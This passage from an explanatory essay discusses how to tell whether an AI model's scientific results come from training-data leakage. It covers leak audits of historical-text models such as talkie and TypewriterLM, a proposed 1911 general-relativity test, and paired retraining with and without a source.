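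Forecasts of events after a model's training cutoff seem even safer, because nobody could have written down the outcome in advance. But a correct answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit of information and may be luck, so a test needs many questions. To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers often ask about events that have already happened since the cutoff, and let the model search only older web pages. Those pages can still reveal the outcome if their owners edited them later or if they link to recent headlines. The choice of questions can also hint at the answers, because people tend to ask about events that turned out to matter.

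### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

The history of science has plenty of hard problems with known solutions, but current models have been trained on texts about them. Replacing the names in a problem does not always stop a model from recognising it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 20 billion weights had to pick out which of two rival theories reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the usual names and in 48% when the researchers replaced them, where guessing would give 50%. But even with the names replaced, it always chose correctly between Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, probably because it recognised the expression 1/√(1 − v²).

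Without the names, the model's accuracy also fell on two invented cases, from 83% to 25%. The training data could not have contained any history of those cases, so part of the overall drop must have a cause other than memorization, such as the loss of meaningful terms.

In principle, training a model only on old text keeps all later history out of its training data. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a similar project in Polish, the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

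Later text got into several of these collections by different routes:

- *Wrong dates.* A library may record a journal under the year of its first issue. TypewriterLM knew about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced both to later volumes of series that began before 1913.
- *Later additions.* Old books can contain modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps.
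- *Transcription.* Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages tend to insert modern facts.
- *Later training.* Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. After such training, an earlier version tended to answer in lists, as modern chatbots do.

An earlier version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The developer of another model, GPT-1900, trained a separate version because the standard one's training data includes some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

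To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 historical events. A strict score required the right year and correct information beyond the question, while a relaxed score required only the information:

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict (relaxed) | Later events recalled, strict (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
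| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |

The table covers the versions that answer questions and, for TypewriterLM, shows the one of two that did better on the strict score. The low leak scores in the last column are little evidence that the training data is clean, because these models fail to recall most of their training data. TypewriterLM recalled one of 1,168 later events under the strict criterion. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, 6.2% of the time, its training data would contain about 1/0.062 ≈ 16 of them, though an estimate from a single case is very rough.

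Talkie has written correct programs in Python, a language from the 1990s that its data could not have taught it directly. Levine and colleagues showed it a few example programs and asked for new ones. Given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote one that moves the letters back, by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But models had 100 attempts at each problem, and a one-character change is easy to make by chance. Every success was a one-line program or a small change to an example.

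The historical models are also weak at tasks much easier than research. On the harder part of a set of school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, talkie 35.6%, and a small modern model 51.6%. Some of the gap comes from unfamiliar language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of another test in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM improved from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern model fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

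### Could a 1911 model find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed the best-known use of such models. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

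A good collection of scientific writing up to the end of 1911 would include many of the parts of general relativity: special relativity, the geometry of curved spaces, and the calculus that Einstein later used to write his equations. It would also include the unexplained part of the drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century. The training data would therefore contain the parts, but nobody would yet have combined them. Passing the test would not show that a model could do without those parts.

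A number that was not yet known would make a good check. In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the Sun's gravity bends a passing ray of starlight. For a ray that grazes the Sun, his formula was

2GM/(c²R),

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This gives about 0.87 arcseconds. General relativity gives 4GM/(c²R), or 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers first tested in 1919. A model that derived the larger value from a theory of its own would be hard to dismiss. Matching Mercury's orbit would be weaker evidence, because the model could adjust a theory to fit a number it had already read.

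But the people running the test know the answer and could give it away. A prompt that suggests treating gravity as the curvature of spacetime already contains the central idea of general relativity. If a modern AI system scores the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, its scores can pass on later physics even when all the training documents are old. The researchers would have to set the prompts and scoring rules in advance, and a fair set of prompts would include some for theories that turned out to be wrong.

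At present, if a model trained on historical text failed to find general relativity, that would show very little, because such a model barely beats guessing on school science. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far weaker than the systems behind the disputed proofs of 2026.

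### Training twice, with and without the source

To measure how much a particular source mattered, researchers can train two models that differ only in that source. Model A trains on all the data. Model B trains on the same data without the suspected document or anything derived from it, such as translations, lecture notes, later papers that repeat its argument, and exercises that another model wrote after reading it. Researchers then give both models the problem many times. If A succeeds with probability p_A on each attempt and B with probability p_B, the effect of the source is

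p_A − p_B.

Suppose that A solves the problem in 30 of 100 attempts and B in 28. Then the source made little difference, and B's solutions show that a model can find the answer without it. If B fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a model with that rate would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. Detecting a rarer ability to solve the problem would take many more attempts.

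Two more controls are necessary. Training involves chance, so two models can differ even if they learn from the same documents. Researchers would therefore have to train several of each. Removing a whole group of papers may also make B worse at the subject in general. A third model, trained without an equal number of similar but unrelated papers, would show how much of the difference comes from this general loss.

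Researchers have run parts of this test on small models. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, for example, compared models trained with and without particular passages, but they measured recitation rather than problem-solving.

In a larger experiment in 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. The filtered models knew less about the subject but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. Further training on 300 million tokens about the subject did not fully restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt, so web access could undo the filtering. Filtering can keep a broad body of knowledge out of a model, but the experiment did not test whether a filtered model could work out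 one missing result.

Levine and colleagues came closest to a matched pair by training a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on recent web pages. The twin did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. On the Python test, models trained on the web did far better than historical ones. But the two sets of training data have almost nothing in common, so the comparison shows the effect of a century of text, not of any one document.

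Cost is the main obstacle for the largest models. By a common estimate, training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For talkie this is

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²².

Each retrained copy of a model with 200 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or about 1,200 times as much compute. The developer would also have to repeat the reinforcement learning, because the original model's attempts during that stage may have depended on the source.

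Researchers can test the effect of a new document using less computing than it would take to retrain a model from scratch. They take a saved copy of the model from before the document existed, continue training it once with the document and once without, and compare the results. This measures the document's effect when added at the end of training, which may differ from its effect in the original run. The test works only if the saved copy was not trained on the document or an earlier draft.

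Texts derived from the answer that researchers don't know about are a harder problem than cost. If B fails, researchers have reason to think that something they removed was necessary, but if B succeeds, a sceptic can still suspect that they missed a paraphrase or that the idea reached B through an earlier model. OpenAI, for example, would have to find and remove Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts and any synthetic text from models trained on them.
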